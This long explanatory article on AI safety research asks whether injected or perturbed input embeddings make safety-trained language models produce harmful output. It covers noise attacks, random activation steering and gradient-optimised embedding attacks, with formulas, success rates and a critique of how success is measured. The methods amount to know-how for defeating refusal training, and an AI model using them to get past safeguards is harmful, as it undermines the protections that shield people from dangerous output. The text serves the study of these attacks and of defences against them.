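# Can injected embeddings make a safety-trained language model produce harmful output?

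## What is a non-token embedding, and how does it enter a model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It first replaces each piece of the input with an embedding, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and every later step works on those vectors. In ordinary use, the vectors come from a fixed table that has one vector for each piece of text. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can bypass the table and enter any numbers they like.

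A non-token embedding is an input vector that matches no entry in the model's embedding table. Such vectors matter for safety because developers mostly use text to teach chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) proposed attacking the input vectors instead of the text in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The question is whether a safety-trained model that receives non-token embeddings will produce content it would otherwise decline to write.

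### From text to the next token

A tokeniser, a simple parsing program, splits a prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The prompt "Why is the sky blue?" would probably become six tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. Each token has a number, which is its place in the list. Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and Mistral-Nemo has one of 131,072, according to *TokEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating tokenisers. A few vocabularies have 250,000 tokens or more, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026).

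The token number then picks out a row of the embedding table. The table has one row per token and d columns, and training sets its values along with the rest of the network. In the model behind *TokEval*, d is 1,536, so the table alone holds about 197 million numbers. The prompt becomes six rows of 1,536 numbers, or in general a matrix of n vectors with d numbers each. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the token numbers play no further part after this. (The *TokEval* model happens to be an exception, since some of its later layers look up a second vector by token number.)

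The matrix passes through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer mixes information between positions and transforms the vector at every position, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the most likely token, or samples one according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a guide to models that handle both images and text, expresses the probability of a text as the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

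The model looks up each token it generates in the embedding table before processing it as input. So even if someone has tampered with the prompt's vectors, the model receives its own output as ordinary token embeddings.

### What the table leaves out

Shrink the vocabulary to four tokens and the vectors to two numbers, so that each embedding is a point on a sheet of paper:

| Token | Embedding |
| --- | --- |
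| cat | (1.0, 0.2) |
| dog | (0.9, 0.4) |
| runs | (−0.3, 1.1) |
| . | (0.0, −0.8) |

The prompt "cat runs" enters the model as (1.0, 0.2) followed by (−0.3, 1.1). Suppose the next layer turns each pair (x, y) into (2x + y, x − y), a miniature version of the matrix multiplications in a real layer. For "cat" the result is (2.2, 0.8). Now put in (0.5, 0.5), which is not the embedding of anything. The result is (1.5, 0) and the computation carries on. Put in (40, −7) and the result is (73, 47). The rule works for every point on the sheet, the table holds four of them, and no step compares the input with the table. (Real layers usually rescale a vector before multiplying it, which tames very large inputs but doesn't involve the table either.)

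Software for running models offers this as a feature. vLLM is a widely used open-source example, and its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that a model is "not limited to" the embeddings of its own vocabulary and describes how to send others. NVIDIA documents an equivalent feature, in which the server checks that the supplied data has a valid encoding and size, then passes it straight to the transformer layers.

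In a real model, token embeddings fill far less of the available space than in the toy example. A choice among 128,256 tokens carries about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 1,536 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 24,576 bits. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) describes all useful prompts as a tiny region, possibly of zero volume, inside the space of possible inputs.

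A model can accept a vector without responding to it sensibly. The point (40, −7), for example, may well yield gibberish. How a model responds to vectors that aren't in its embedding table has to be tested, and there is no reason to expect the same result for every kind of vector.

### Four sources of non-token embeddings

The crudest source is a random number generator. Draw d numbers and insert them at some position in the prompt. A 2023 forum post gave such synthetic vectors the name "nokens". (Glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that hardly ever occurred in the training text, can also make a model behave oddly, but their vectors are in the table.)

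Dubey and colleagues use a gentler method, which keeps the whole prompt and adds random noise to its embeddings. They add to each number in the prompt's matrix an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This moves every embedding a distance of roughly σ√d in a random direction. If σ is small, the embedding stays close to that of the original token, but if σ is large, the noise can be larger than the original vector.

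An attacker can use optimisation to find vectors that make a desired output more likely. Everything after the table lookup is smooth arithmetic, so software can calculate how a small change in each input number would change the probability of that output. It adjusts all the numbers slightly to raise the probability and repeats, while the model's weights stay fixed. This doesn't work directly on tokens, because there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". In *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), the main study of this kind of attack, the optimised vectors match no real word or token.

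The same procedure has an older, ordinary use. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) adapted a large model to new tasks without retraining it. They placed a few learned vectors, called a "soft prompt", in front of the embedded text and optimised only those vectors for correct answers. They used T5, a Google model that handles every task by taking in text and producing text. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, soft prompts for the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, matched the results of retraining the entire model. A soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers per task, compared with 11 billion for a retrained copy, and even a single vector worked well with a model this large.

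This is fairly strong evidence that a model can respond usefully to inputs outside its vocabulary, since nobody had trained T5 to use those vectors. Lester and colleagues could not interpret most of them, although vectors that started as the embeddings of the answer labels usually stayed nearest to those labels. An embedding attack differs from prompt tuning mainly in the output it optimises for.

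The remaining source is an encoder, a separate network that turns images or sound into vectors for the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how this works in Gemma 3, an open-weight model family from Google. The encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and computes a vector for each. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 vectors, and a linear projection gives them the same width as the model's text embeddings before they go into the prompt. Other designs, such as the one in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), interleave image vectors with the text in much the same way.

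Engineers call these vectors "visual tokens", which is confusing here because they don't come from a vocabulary or even lie near the model's word embeddings. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared image vectors with a model's word embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For most image patches, the closest word scored only about 0.1. Developers train the model to handle image vectors, but not random or optimised ones, so good behaviour on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of good behaviour on arbitrary points in the same space.

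Injecting random vectors or noise requires only the ability to write to the model's input layer. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, as can users of a server that accepts embeddings. Optimisation as described above also requires gradients, and so in practice a copy of the weights. Using an encoder requires no special access, since any user of an image or audio service can upload a file, but that user controls the pixels or sound and influences the vectors only indirectly.

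### Refusal training

After its first round of training, on a huge body of text, a model will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. Fine-tuning often gives the model what *HarmBench* calls a refusal mechanism, which identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

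For a text model, every prompt in that fine-tuning is text that passes through the tokeniser and the table, so refusal training only uses sequences of table entries. The effect may still carry over to other inputs, as the effects of training often do, but nothing in the procedure tests for this. The standard definition of a jailbreak, an input that gets around refusal, is also limited to tokens. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as a search over token sequences of any length, which excludes non-token embeddings.

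### Counting harmful answers

To measure how often an attack works, researchers need a list of harmful requests and a way to decide whether an answer complies. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text-only and 110 involve an image. JailbreakBench has 100, in ten categories, and pairs each with a harmless request on the same subject to detect models that refuse everything.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that elicit the harmful behaviour. In HarmBench's notation, an attack produces N test inputs x₁ to x_N for a behaviour y, the model f answers each, and a judge c returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise:

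ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

The success rate also depends on other details of the procedure. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model may write could shift the rate by up to 30% with the simple text-matching judges used in earlier work.

The judge is nearly always another language model, because people are reluctant to read thousands of such answers. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. A judge that matches fixed phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while Llama-3-70B with a suitable prompt agreed 90.7% of the time. HarmBench's judge model agreed 78.3% of the time and marked 26.8% of the harmless answers as harmful. This false positive rate matters because the 2024 experiments by Schwinn and colleagues rely on that judge.

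More recent evidence suggests that automatic judges are even less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and they rated only 1,437 of them harmful. The four judges tested on the labelled data did little better than chance on average. These were deliberately hard cases, with the obvious refusals filtered out, and all the attacks worked through text, so the results don't apply directly to embedding attacks. But altered embeddings can also produce garbled or off-topic answers, and there is no obvious reason why judges would classify those more accurately. Dubey and colleagues put such answers in a separate "degenerate" class and read every answer that their judge had marked as unsafe, which makes their counts easier to trust.

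An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each independent try has a 10% chance of success, the chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. In general, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance of success on each try. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published study that used 392 tries per request, where a 1% chance per try is enough for a 98% success rate. That study compared its success rate over many tries with a rival method's single-try rate and concluded that its own method was better.

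Both ways of counting are valid. A person with a downloaded model can try as many times as they like, so the share of requests that succeed at least once in 20 tries may be the more realistic number for them. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, and one can't be calculated from the other alone. For example, if one request in ten succeeds every time and the other nine never do, the rate is 10% for both a single try and 20 tries. Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, independently each time, 20 harmless answers would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

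Both of the main embedding studies count an attack on a request as successful if any of several tries works, but they define a try differently. Dubey and colleagues start with 20 runs per prompt, each with fresh noise, so the tries are independent, and they continue with any prompt that has not yet succeeded. Their 100% success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B includes seven prompts that took more than 20 runs, and up to 160, while the other attacks in the comparison were limited to 20. Schwinn and colleagues check the model's answer at 20 evenly spaced points along an optimisation run and report a cumulative attack success rate. Those 20 checks share one set of gradually changing vectors, so the formula for independent tries does not apply to them.

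Any such figure also needs a baseline with no attack. On JailbreakBench, with 20 runs per prompt and unaltered embeddings, the six open-weight models in the study by Dubey and colleagues gave unsafe answers to between 8% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 99% (Mistral-7B) of the requests. A 100% success rate against Mistral-7B would therefore show almost nothing about the effect of altering embeddings, unlike the same rate against Llama-3.1-8B.

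## Do random vectors or random noise weaken refusal?

The first sign that unfamiliar input vectors can disrupt a model's behaviour came from tokens in the ordinary vocabulary. In early 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins, working at the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, clustered the token embeddings of OpenAI's GPT models and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same strange strings kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 responded to these tokens by changing the subject, spelling out unrelated words or insulting the user, and one token made it reply "You are a banana" about half the time.

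They then ran all 50,257 tokens through the GPT-3 model and gave the suspicious ones to ChatGPT, which failed to repeat 374 of them. About 241 of these were fragments of familiar words that rarely stand alone. They classed the other 133 or so, the glitch tokens, as "truly weird".

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokeniser's vocabulary came from raw web pages, including forum threads, game logs and the code behind online shops, while the models were trained on a more selective collection. Some strings therefore had embeddings but hardly ever occurred in training. A commenter on their post added that training would barely move the embedding of such a token from its random starting value, at least in models that use separate embedding tables for input and output. If that's right, a glitch token's embedding is nearly a random vector.

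None of this tested refusal, because the prompts only asked the model to repeat a string and made no harmful request. The insults were still out of character for a model trained to be helpful.

### The nokens proposal

Later in 2023, the forum post that coined the word "noken" proposed that if a barely trained vector is enough to confuse a model, researchers can generate as many vectors as they like instead of searching for rare tokens. The post listed three ways to do so: sample from the distribution used to initialise the embedding table, sample from an approximation of the trained embeddings, or perturb real embeddings. Another language model would then sort the resulting behaviours so that researchers could search through large numbers of vectors.

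The project's main question was whether any of these vectors could make a model trained with human feedback behave in a coherent but unwanted way, since a model that only writes gibberish is harmless. If they could, developers would have many new failures to train against. The author then wanted to know whether such training would also reduce bad behaviour on ordinary text, and thought the plan's value for alignment depended on this.

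The post contained no experiments, and its author had several doubts. Failures on random vectors might be unrelated to the failures that matter in practice. Searching over short strings of real tokens might be more useful, since people can type them. The space of possible vectors might also be too large for any known method to change a model's behaviour over much of it.

### Noise added to a harmful request

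In October 2026, Dubey and colleagues published a large test of perturbed embeddings, the post's third option. They add Gaussian noise once to the embeddings of a harmful request, before the model starts to answer, and leave the model's weights unchanged.

The experiment tested six open-weight chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, starting with 20 runs per request. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, sorted the answers into three classes. "Safe" answers refuse or deflect, "unsafe" answers supply some or all of the harmful material, and "degenerate" answers are unrelated to the request, made up, or in another language without harmful content. A request counts as broken if any run gives an unsafe answer.

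| Model | Broken without noise, 20 runs | Broken with noise, 20 runs | Most runs needed for any request | Average runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 16 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 93% | 160 | 9.02 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 100% | 14 | 1.71 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 100% | 8 | 1.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 15 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 12 | 1.6 |

With the extra runs for Qwen, all 100 requests eventually succeeded on every model. Repeated tries can't explain the rise from 8% to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B, because the model also had 20 runs per request without noise and chose its words partly at random in both conditions. If the average request took 1.8 runs with noise, at least 60 of the 100 succeeded by the second run.

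Dubey and colleagues compared noise with five other attacks, each limited to 20 runs. The most successful of the five removes a direction linked to refusal from the model's activations. It succeeded on 93.7% of requests on average across the six models, and optimised embeddings succeeded on 81%. Noise would average 98.8% if it were also limited to 20 runs, which is still the highest.

### Why harmful answers peak at a middle noise level

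As the noise level increased, the share of unsafe answers from every model rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was sharp for Llama, GLM and Qwen but gradual for Phi-4-mini. At noise levels above the peak, the models produced increasingly degenerate text.

A simple way to picture this is to split a harmful answer into two conditions. The request has to survive the noise well enough for the model to work out what the user wants, and the model has to fail to refuse it:

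P(harmful answer) = P(request survives) × P(no refusal, given that it survives)

The first factor starts near 1 and falls as noise increases. The second starts near 0 in a well-trained model and, judging by the results, rises. Take some invented numbers. With a little noise the two factors might be 0.99 and 0.05, which gives a 5% chance of a harmful answer. With moderate noise they might be 0.8 and 0.6, which gives 48%. With heavy noise they might be 0.1 and 0.9, which gives 9%. The peak exists because refusal breaks down at a lower noise level than comprehension does. (Why refusal should be the more fragile of the two is a separate question.)

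This account doesn't explain why many answers stayed safe even under heavy noise. When the noise makes a request unreadable, the model may sometimes output a reply saying so, and the judge may count that reply as a deflection.

Other work faces the same trade-off. In *XBreaking*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2025) add noise to the weights of selected layers, aiming for a level that loosens a model's restrictions while preserving its basic abilities. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) limits the damage by changing only one coordinate in the embeddings of a request's dangerous words.

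It is surprising how much noise a request can survive. At the best level for each model, the length of the noise ranged from 6% to 240% of the length of the prompt's own embeddings, and Dubey and colleagues call it remarkable that the meaning gets through at the upper end. Geometry makes it less mysterious. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost exactly at right angles to any given embedding. If the noise is r times as long as the embedding, the cosine similarity between the noisy vector and the original is therefore about

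1 / √(1 + r²)

For r = 2.4, this similarity is 0.38. Two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.016, and the closest of 128,256 unrelated tokens would have a similarity of only about 0.07. So the noisy vector is still closer in direction to its original word than to any unrelated one. This argument is rough, because words with related meanings have similar embeddings and are easier to confuse. The published ratios also count the padding that fills the rest of the model's input, so the ratio for the words themselves may differ.

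### How much the 100% figure means

The 100% figure is limited evidence that noise defeats refusal training, because three of the six models often complied without noise. SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-7B complied with nearly every request before any noise was added, and GLM-4-9B complied with more than half, so the evidence comes mostly from Llama, Qwen and Phi. Those three models are enough to show that the effect is real, but not how common it is. None of the six models has more than 9 billion parameters.

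The noise level also had to suit the model. Dubey and colleagues tried several levels on a small sample of harmful requests and chose the one that produced the most unsafe answers. The best levels for different models differed by a factor of more than 25. Tuning one number per model leaves little room for fitting the attack to individual requests, so this doesn't invalidate the success rates. But their description of the process as the same for all models and free of preprocessing needs qualifying. Someone attacking a new model would first have to find its best level, and on a model where success peaks sharply around that level, a poor guess would work much less well.

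Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the six models, kept refusing longest. The unperturbed model never got the extra runs, so the fair comparison is 93% with noise against 13% without it, which is still a very large effect.

Dubey and colleagues list eight cases across three models in which noise succeeded and all five other attacks failed. Five of the eight ask for a medical treatment plan, two ask for a bot that recommends investments, and one asks for an explicit story. JailbreakBench classes these requests as misuse, but a chatbot's treatment plan is not the kind of output that worries people most about jailbreaks.

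The paper also reports that two much graver requests, one for harassment and one for help with a school shooting, resisted every other attack on every model. That can't be literally true, because in the paper's own results optimised embeddings succeeded on all 100 requests against SmolLM3-3B. The claim presumably holds for some of the models.

The mild examples don't undermine the main result, since noise broke refusal on all 100 requests and the benchmark includes many serious ones. But they weaken the suggestion that noise elicits especially dangerous material that other attacks miss. The "unsafe" label is also a poor measure of how useful an answer is, since it covers partial answers and harmful passages that repeat in a loop. Nobody measured whether the noise made the answers less accurate or detailed than those of a model with no refusal training.

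### Noise and random directions inside the model

Adding noise after the embedding layer can also increase harmful output. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations that pass between layers and found that harmful output rose by as much as 27%.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested a related technique, activation steering, which people normally use to control a model's style or behaviour. They choose one layer and add the same vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation x at each position:

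x′ = x + αv

Unlike the noise in the embedding experiment, this vector is the same at every position and is still applied while the model writes its answer. In the random version, v is a random direction, and the added vector is 0.75 to 2 times as long as an average activation.

When 1,000 random directions were applied to each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, an average of 17% of Llama3-8B's answers and 10% of Qwen2.5-7B's were harmful. As with embedding noise, stronger steering did not always produce more harmful answers, because strong steering made the answers incoherent and the judge counted all nonsense as safe. For Llama3-8B, steering worked best in the middle layers and much less well in the late ones.

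The 17% rate is the chance that one random direction works on one request. If every request were equally hard, 20 independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once about 98% of the time, so much of the gap between 17% and 100% probably comes from how successes are counted.

The rates on Llama3-8B varied by subject, from 27% for malware and hacking down to 6% for expert advice, the category that includes the medical requests. So although the requests that only worked with embedding noise were mild in content, harmful answers to them were hard to elicit, possibly because a model can easily respond to a medical question with general information and a warning, which a judge would count as safe.

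The size of the steering effect is less certain than its existence. Korznikov and colleagues initially reported that random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the prompt. The abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* on the ICLR conference website gives a range of 1–13%. A co-author's forum summary, *Rogue scalpel*, keeps the higher range but lowers some of the other counts. The lower range is safer to rely on.

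According to that summary, 387 of the 1,000 random directions overcame refusal on at least five of the 100 requests, but a direction that worked on one request usually failed on others. To find a vector that worked more widely, Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random directions that had each worked on the same single request. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each direction and keeps whatever they share. On average across the models they tried, the combined vector worked on the other 99 requests about four times as often as a random one. The rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3-7B and roughly doubled to 50.4% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but on Qwen2.5-32B the combined vector did worse than a random one. The result for the larger Llama suggests that random disturbances can defeat refusal in models well above 9 billion parameters.

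Steering towards a harmless concept can also weaken refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42%. The study links this increase to overlap with the model's refusal direction, a direction in activation space that controls whether it refuses. The co-author of the steering paper argues that such overlap is too rare in random directions to explain their effect.

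An older result seems to conflict with this, but it didn't test refusal. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) added random vectors to the activations of GPT-2-XL and concluded that the model was "somewhat resistant to random perturbation". The experiment looked at the general character of the model's text, and GPT-2-XL had no refusal training. A model can stop refusing while still writing fluently, and an attacker needs both.

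### Random edits to ordinary text

Refusal can also fail when random changes are made to the text of a request, so that the input still consists of ordinary tokens. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, made 25 randomly altered copies of each of 450 harmful requests and gave them to 17 models. Some alterations inserted a string of random characters before, after or inside the request. Others changed, added or deleted about one character in twenty throughout it. On the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, the alterations raised the attack success rate by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points.

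Vega and colleagues tested a weakness in this comparison. In their main experiments the model always picked its most likely next token, so an unaltered request produced the same answer every time, while the altered copies gave 25 chances of a different one. When they let the model sample 25 answers to the unaltered request, adding random edits to sampling tended to reduce the success rate. Only deleting characters still helped, and only on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. Most of the original gain therefore seems to have come from getting 25 different answers, whether through edits or sampling.

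The embedding experiment doesn't have this problem, since its unperturbed models also sampled 20 answers per request. Compared with a fair baseline, embedding noise looks far more powerful than typing errors, but the two studies used different requests, models and judges, so the size of the difference is unknown. Embedding noise can also be adjusted continuously and spread over every word, whereas even a single typing error can replace a whole token.

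*Can typos cause harm* (2026) found that typing errors and paraphrases in harmful requests could turn a refusal into an unsafe answer, or an unsafe answer into a refusal. An attacker still benefits, because he can discard the refusals and keep the one answer he wants.

That asymmetry also explains how noise in the embeddings can serve as a defence. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) add random noise to a prompt's embeddings and aggregate the results as the model generates each token, to protect against jailbreaks. Suppose that each noisy copy of a request has a 30% chance of getting a harmful answer. An attacker who makes 20 independent tries will get at least one harmful answer 99.9% of the time. If a defender ran the same 20 copies and took a majority vote, the result would be harmful less than 2% of the time. (Voting on whole answers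 is simpler than their method, but the principle is similar.) Voting only helps if most copies get safe answers. At the noise levels that Dubey and colleagues selected, many requests succeeded on the first or second run, so a defender would need to use less noise.

### Vectors that come from no prompt

These experiments all add embedding noise to a real request. A noisy embedding still partly encodes its original word, and the attack depends on this because the model needs to recover the topic of the request. A wholly random vector has no original word, and in 4,096 dimensions it is almost at right angles to any given word's embedding. A prompt made only of random vectors would contain no harmful request for the model to comply with. A proper test of nokens would keep the request intact and insert random vectors beside it.

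The closest experiments with random vectors used models without refusal training. In *Mapping the semantic void*, forum writer mwatkins (2023) inserted synthetic vectors into GPT-J, an open model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, and asked it to define them as if they were words. mwatkins sampled 100 random vectors at a chosen distance from the average of all token embeddings, put each into the sentence "A typical definition of … is" and let the model finish it. A follow-up, *Mapping the semantic void III*, moved particular embeddings by random amounts to see how quickly their meaning decayed.

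GPT-J wrote definitions for these vectors whose subjects depended on each vector's distance from the average embedding. A few themes recurred, including holes, small flat yellowish-white things and people who don't belong to some group. *What's up with all the non-Mormons* extended the experiment to fifteen other open models from four families and found many of the same oddly specific answers.

In these results, a synthetic vector can make a model produce fluent, repeatable text, which counts against the idea that it simply breaks the model. This meets the "coherent" half of the noken post's crux. The other half remains open because all of these were base models, trained to continue text but not to refuse. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that inserts random vectors next to an intact harmful request in a safety-trained model and counts the refusals.

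Vega and colleagues inserted random strings, which are perhaps the closest substitute for random nokens, since they also put meaningless material beside a request. The strings were generally less effective than edits to the request's own characters, and on some models less than half as effective. If vectors behave like strings in this respect, which is far from certain, a few nokens beside an untouched request would weaken refusal less than noise spread over the request itself.

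## How are embeddings optimised to overcome refusal, and how often does it work?

Several groups have put optimised vectors beside an intact harmful request, but random vectors remain untested there. The optimisation method comes from the 2023 paper by Schwinn and colleagues. An attacker adds a short block of vectors after a request the model would refuse, then adjusts them until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

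The attacker only has to write that opening, which usually repeats the request in an agreeable form ("Sure, here is a guide to …") and contains none of the harmful detail. The method relies on the fact that chat models tend to keep complying once they have started, which token-level attacks had already exploited.

### The loss and the update

Let x be the embeddings of the request, a the inserted vectors, and y₁ to yₘ the tokens of the opening. The attacker wants to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

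L(a) = −[log p(y₁ | x, a) + log p(y₂ | x, a, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, a, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a token after everything before it. The loss is zero if every token in the opening has probability 1, and it grows as any of them becomes less likely. Suppose an opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. The loss is about 7.1, and nearly all of it comes from the first token, where the model would have started to refuse. Raising the first token's probability to 0.8 cuts the loss to about 0.43.

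The model's weights stay frozen, and each iteration changes only the inserted vectors:

a ← a − α · sign(∇L(a))

The gradient ∇L(a) has one entry for each number in a, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Every number therefore moves by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. For example, if a is (0.5, 0.5), the gradient is (0.02, −3) and α is 0.1, the new vector is (0.4, 0.6). Ordinary gradient descent would have moved the second number 150 times as far as the first. (The 2023 paper prints a plus sign in this formula, which would make the opening less likely. The 2024 study has the minus.)

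Schwinn and colleagues reported in 2023 that the attack also succeeded without taking the sign of the gradient, but needed about ten times as many iterations. For the 2024 study, they compared four kinds of gradient descent and chose the signed version because it was the most stable. They set no limit on how far the vectors could move. Attacks on image classifiers usually need such a limit to keep the picture looking normal, but people don't see the embeddings.

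The loss scores each token of the opening as if the model had already written the ones before it, and it doesn't cover anything after the opening. The loss can therefore be very low even when the model goes on to refuse in the next sentence, wander off the subject or repeat itself. Much of the disagreement about how well the attack works comes from how researchers treat those cases.

### Searching over tokens instead

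Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known token-level attack, also tries to make an agreeable opening more likely, but each inserted vector has to be a row of the embedding table. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a suffix of 20 tokens can take about 10¹⁰² forms. The gradient still helps a little. Replacing token u with token v should change the loss by roughly

(e_v − e_u) · ∇L

where e_u and e_v are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient at that position. This estimate is accurate only for small moves, and the distance from one token to another is not small. GCG therefore uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist of replacements, runs the model on many of them and keeps the best. That can take thousands of runs per request. The embedding attack needs no shortlist, and it moves every number in every inserted vector at once.

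In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) measure fairly directly how much an attack's success rate falls when it is limited to real tokens. They attacked Google's Gemma-2-9B by gradient descent on embeddings. When the vectors could take any value, the attack succeeded on 95.3% of requests. A related attack that rounds each vector to the nearest token at the start of every pass succeeded on 57.1%, even though it could submit several candidate prompts per request. The two attacks differ in a few other settings, so rounding may not explain the whole gap.

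Token search has also become faster. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) use an adjustable mixture of tokens at each position during the search, instead of a single token. Their method ran 33 times as fast as standard GCG and succeeded more often, though larger models resisted it within their computing budget. Comparisons with the original GCG therefore overstate the current speed advantage of embedding attacks.

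### Individual and universal attacks

An individual attack optimises a separate block of vectors for each request. A universal attack looks for one block that works on many, by minimising the average loss over N requests:

L_universal(a) = (1/N) · [L₁(a) + L₂(a) + … + L_N(a)]

Each Lᵢ uses its own request and its own opening, but a is the same throughout. Because the block is shared, it can't depend on the wording of any one request and has to push the model towards agreeing in general. An attacker can then use it on a new request without further optimisation, so the important test is whether it works on requests outside the N used to find it.

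### The 2024 results

Schwinn and colleagues tested individual attacks on the standard requests in HarmBench. They reported a cumulative success rate of 100% on Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, the much larger Llama-3-70B and two models trained specifically to resist attacks.

The results for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B are the strongest evidence. Every token-level attack in the comparison succeeded on at least 61% of requests against Vicuna and Mistral, and the Mistral in the study's list of models is the base version, which has no refusal training. On Llama-2-7B, three of the four token-level attacks succeeded on 34.5% of requests or fewer. The fourth also reached 100%, but it needs a hand-written template for each model. The result for Llama-3-70B shows that the attack isn't limited to small models. Nobody has yet shown this for embedding noise.

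The universal attack optimised one block of embeddings on half of the requests and was tested on the other half. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 91.6% of the unseen requests after only 20 iterations, faster than fine-tuning the refusals away. This is arguably the more important result, because the block cannot contain anything specific to requests that were not used to optimise it.

The reported average time per attack was 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 213 to 2,216 seconds for token-level attacks. Those times are too short for a complete run. The runs against the specially trained models had 2,000 iterations, and 2,000 forward and backward passes through a model of that size would take far longer than 1.4 seconds on the hardware used. The times fit better with producing the agreeable opening, which took nine iterations on average.

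A later test in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) showed a smaller speed advantage. With up to 300 iterations and early stopping, the embedding attack took 1.19 minutes per request on average, while three text-based attacks took between 4 and 9.2 minutes. The embedding attack was about three to eight times as fast here, rather than hundreds of times.

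### Is the text any good?

An attack that leaves a model babbling would be of little use, so Schwinn and colleagues measured the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 10 means that the model scoring the text was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Fluent text scores low and gibberish scores high. On every model tested, answers under attack had lower perplexity than answers without it, and the difference was greatest for Mistral.

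Low perplexity rules out gibberish, but it is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because repetition also lowers perplexity. A phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared several times, and the 2023 paper had already noted that attacked models sometimes repeated one harmful phrase over and over.

They also scored each answer with toxic-bert, a classifier that rates toxic language from 0 to 1. The attack raised toxicity significantly on Llama-2 and Mistral but not on Vicuna. For a universal attack on Llama-2, answers tended to be more toxic when the loss was lower, which suggests that the objective at least roughly tracks the behaviour the attacker wants. But the classifier measures offensive wording, so polite instructions for something dangerous could score close to zero.

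Counting successes cumulatively over 20 checks makes the 100% figure easier to reach. Each check also gave the model the agreeable opening, after the request and the inserted vectors, so the model did not have to produce the opening itself. The main comparison doesn't include a run with the opening but without the vectors, so it doesn't show how much the opening achieves on its own.

### Keeping the vectors near the vocabulary

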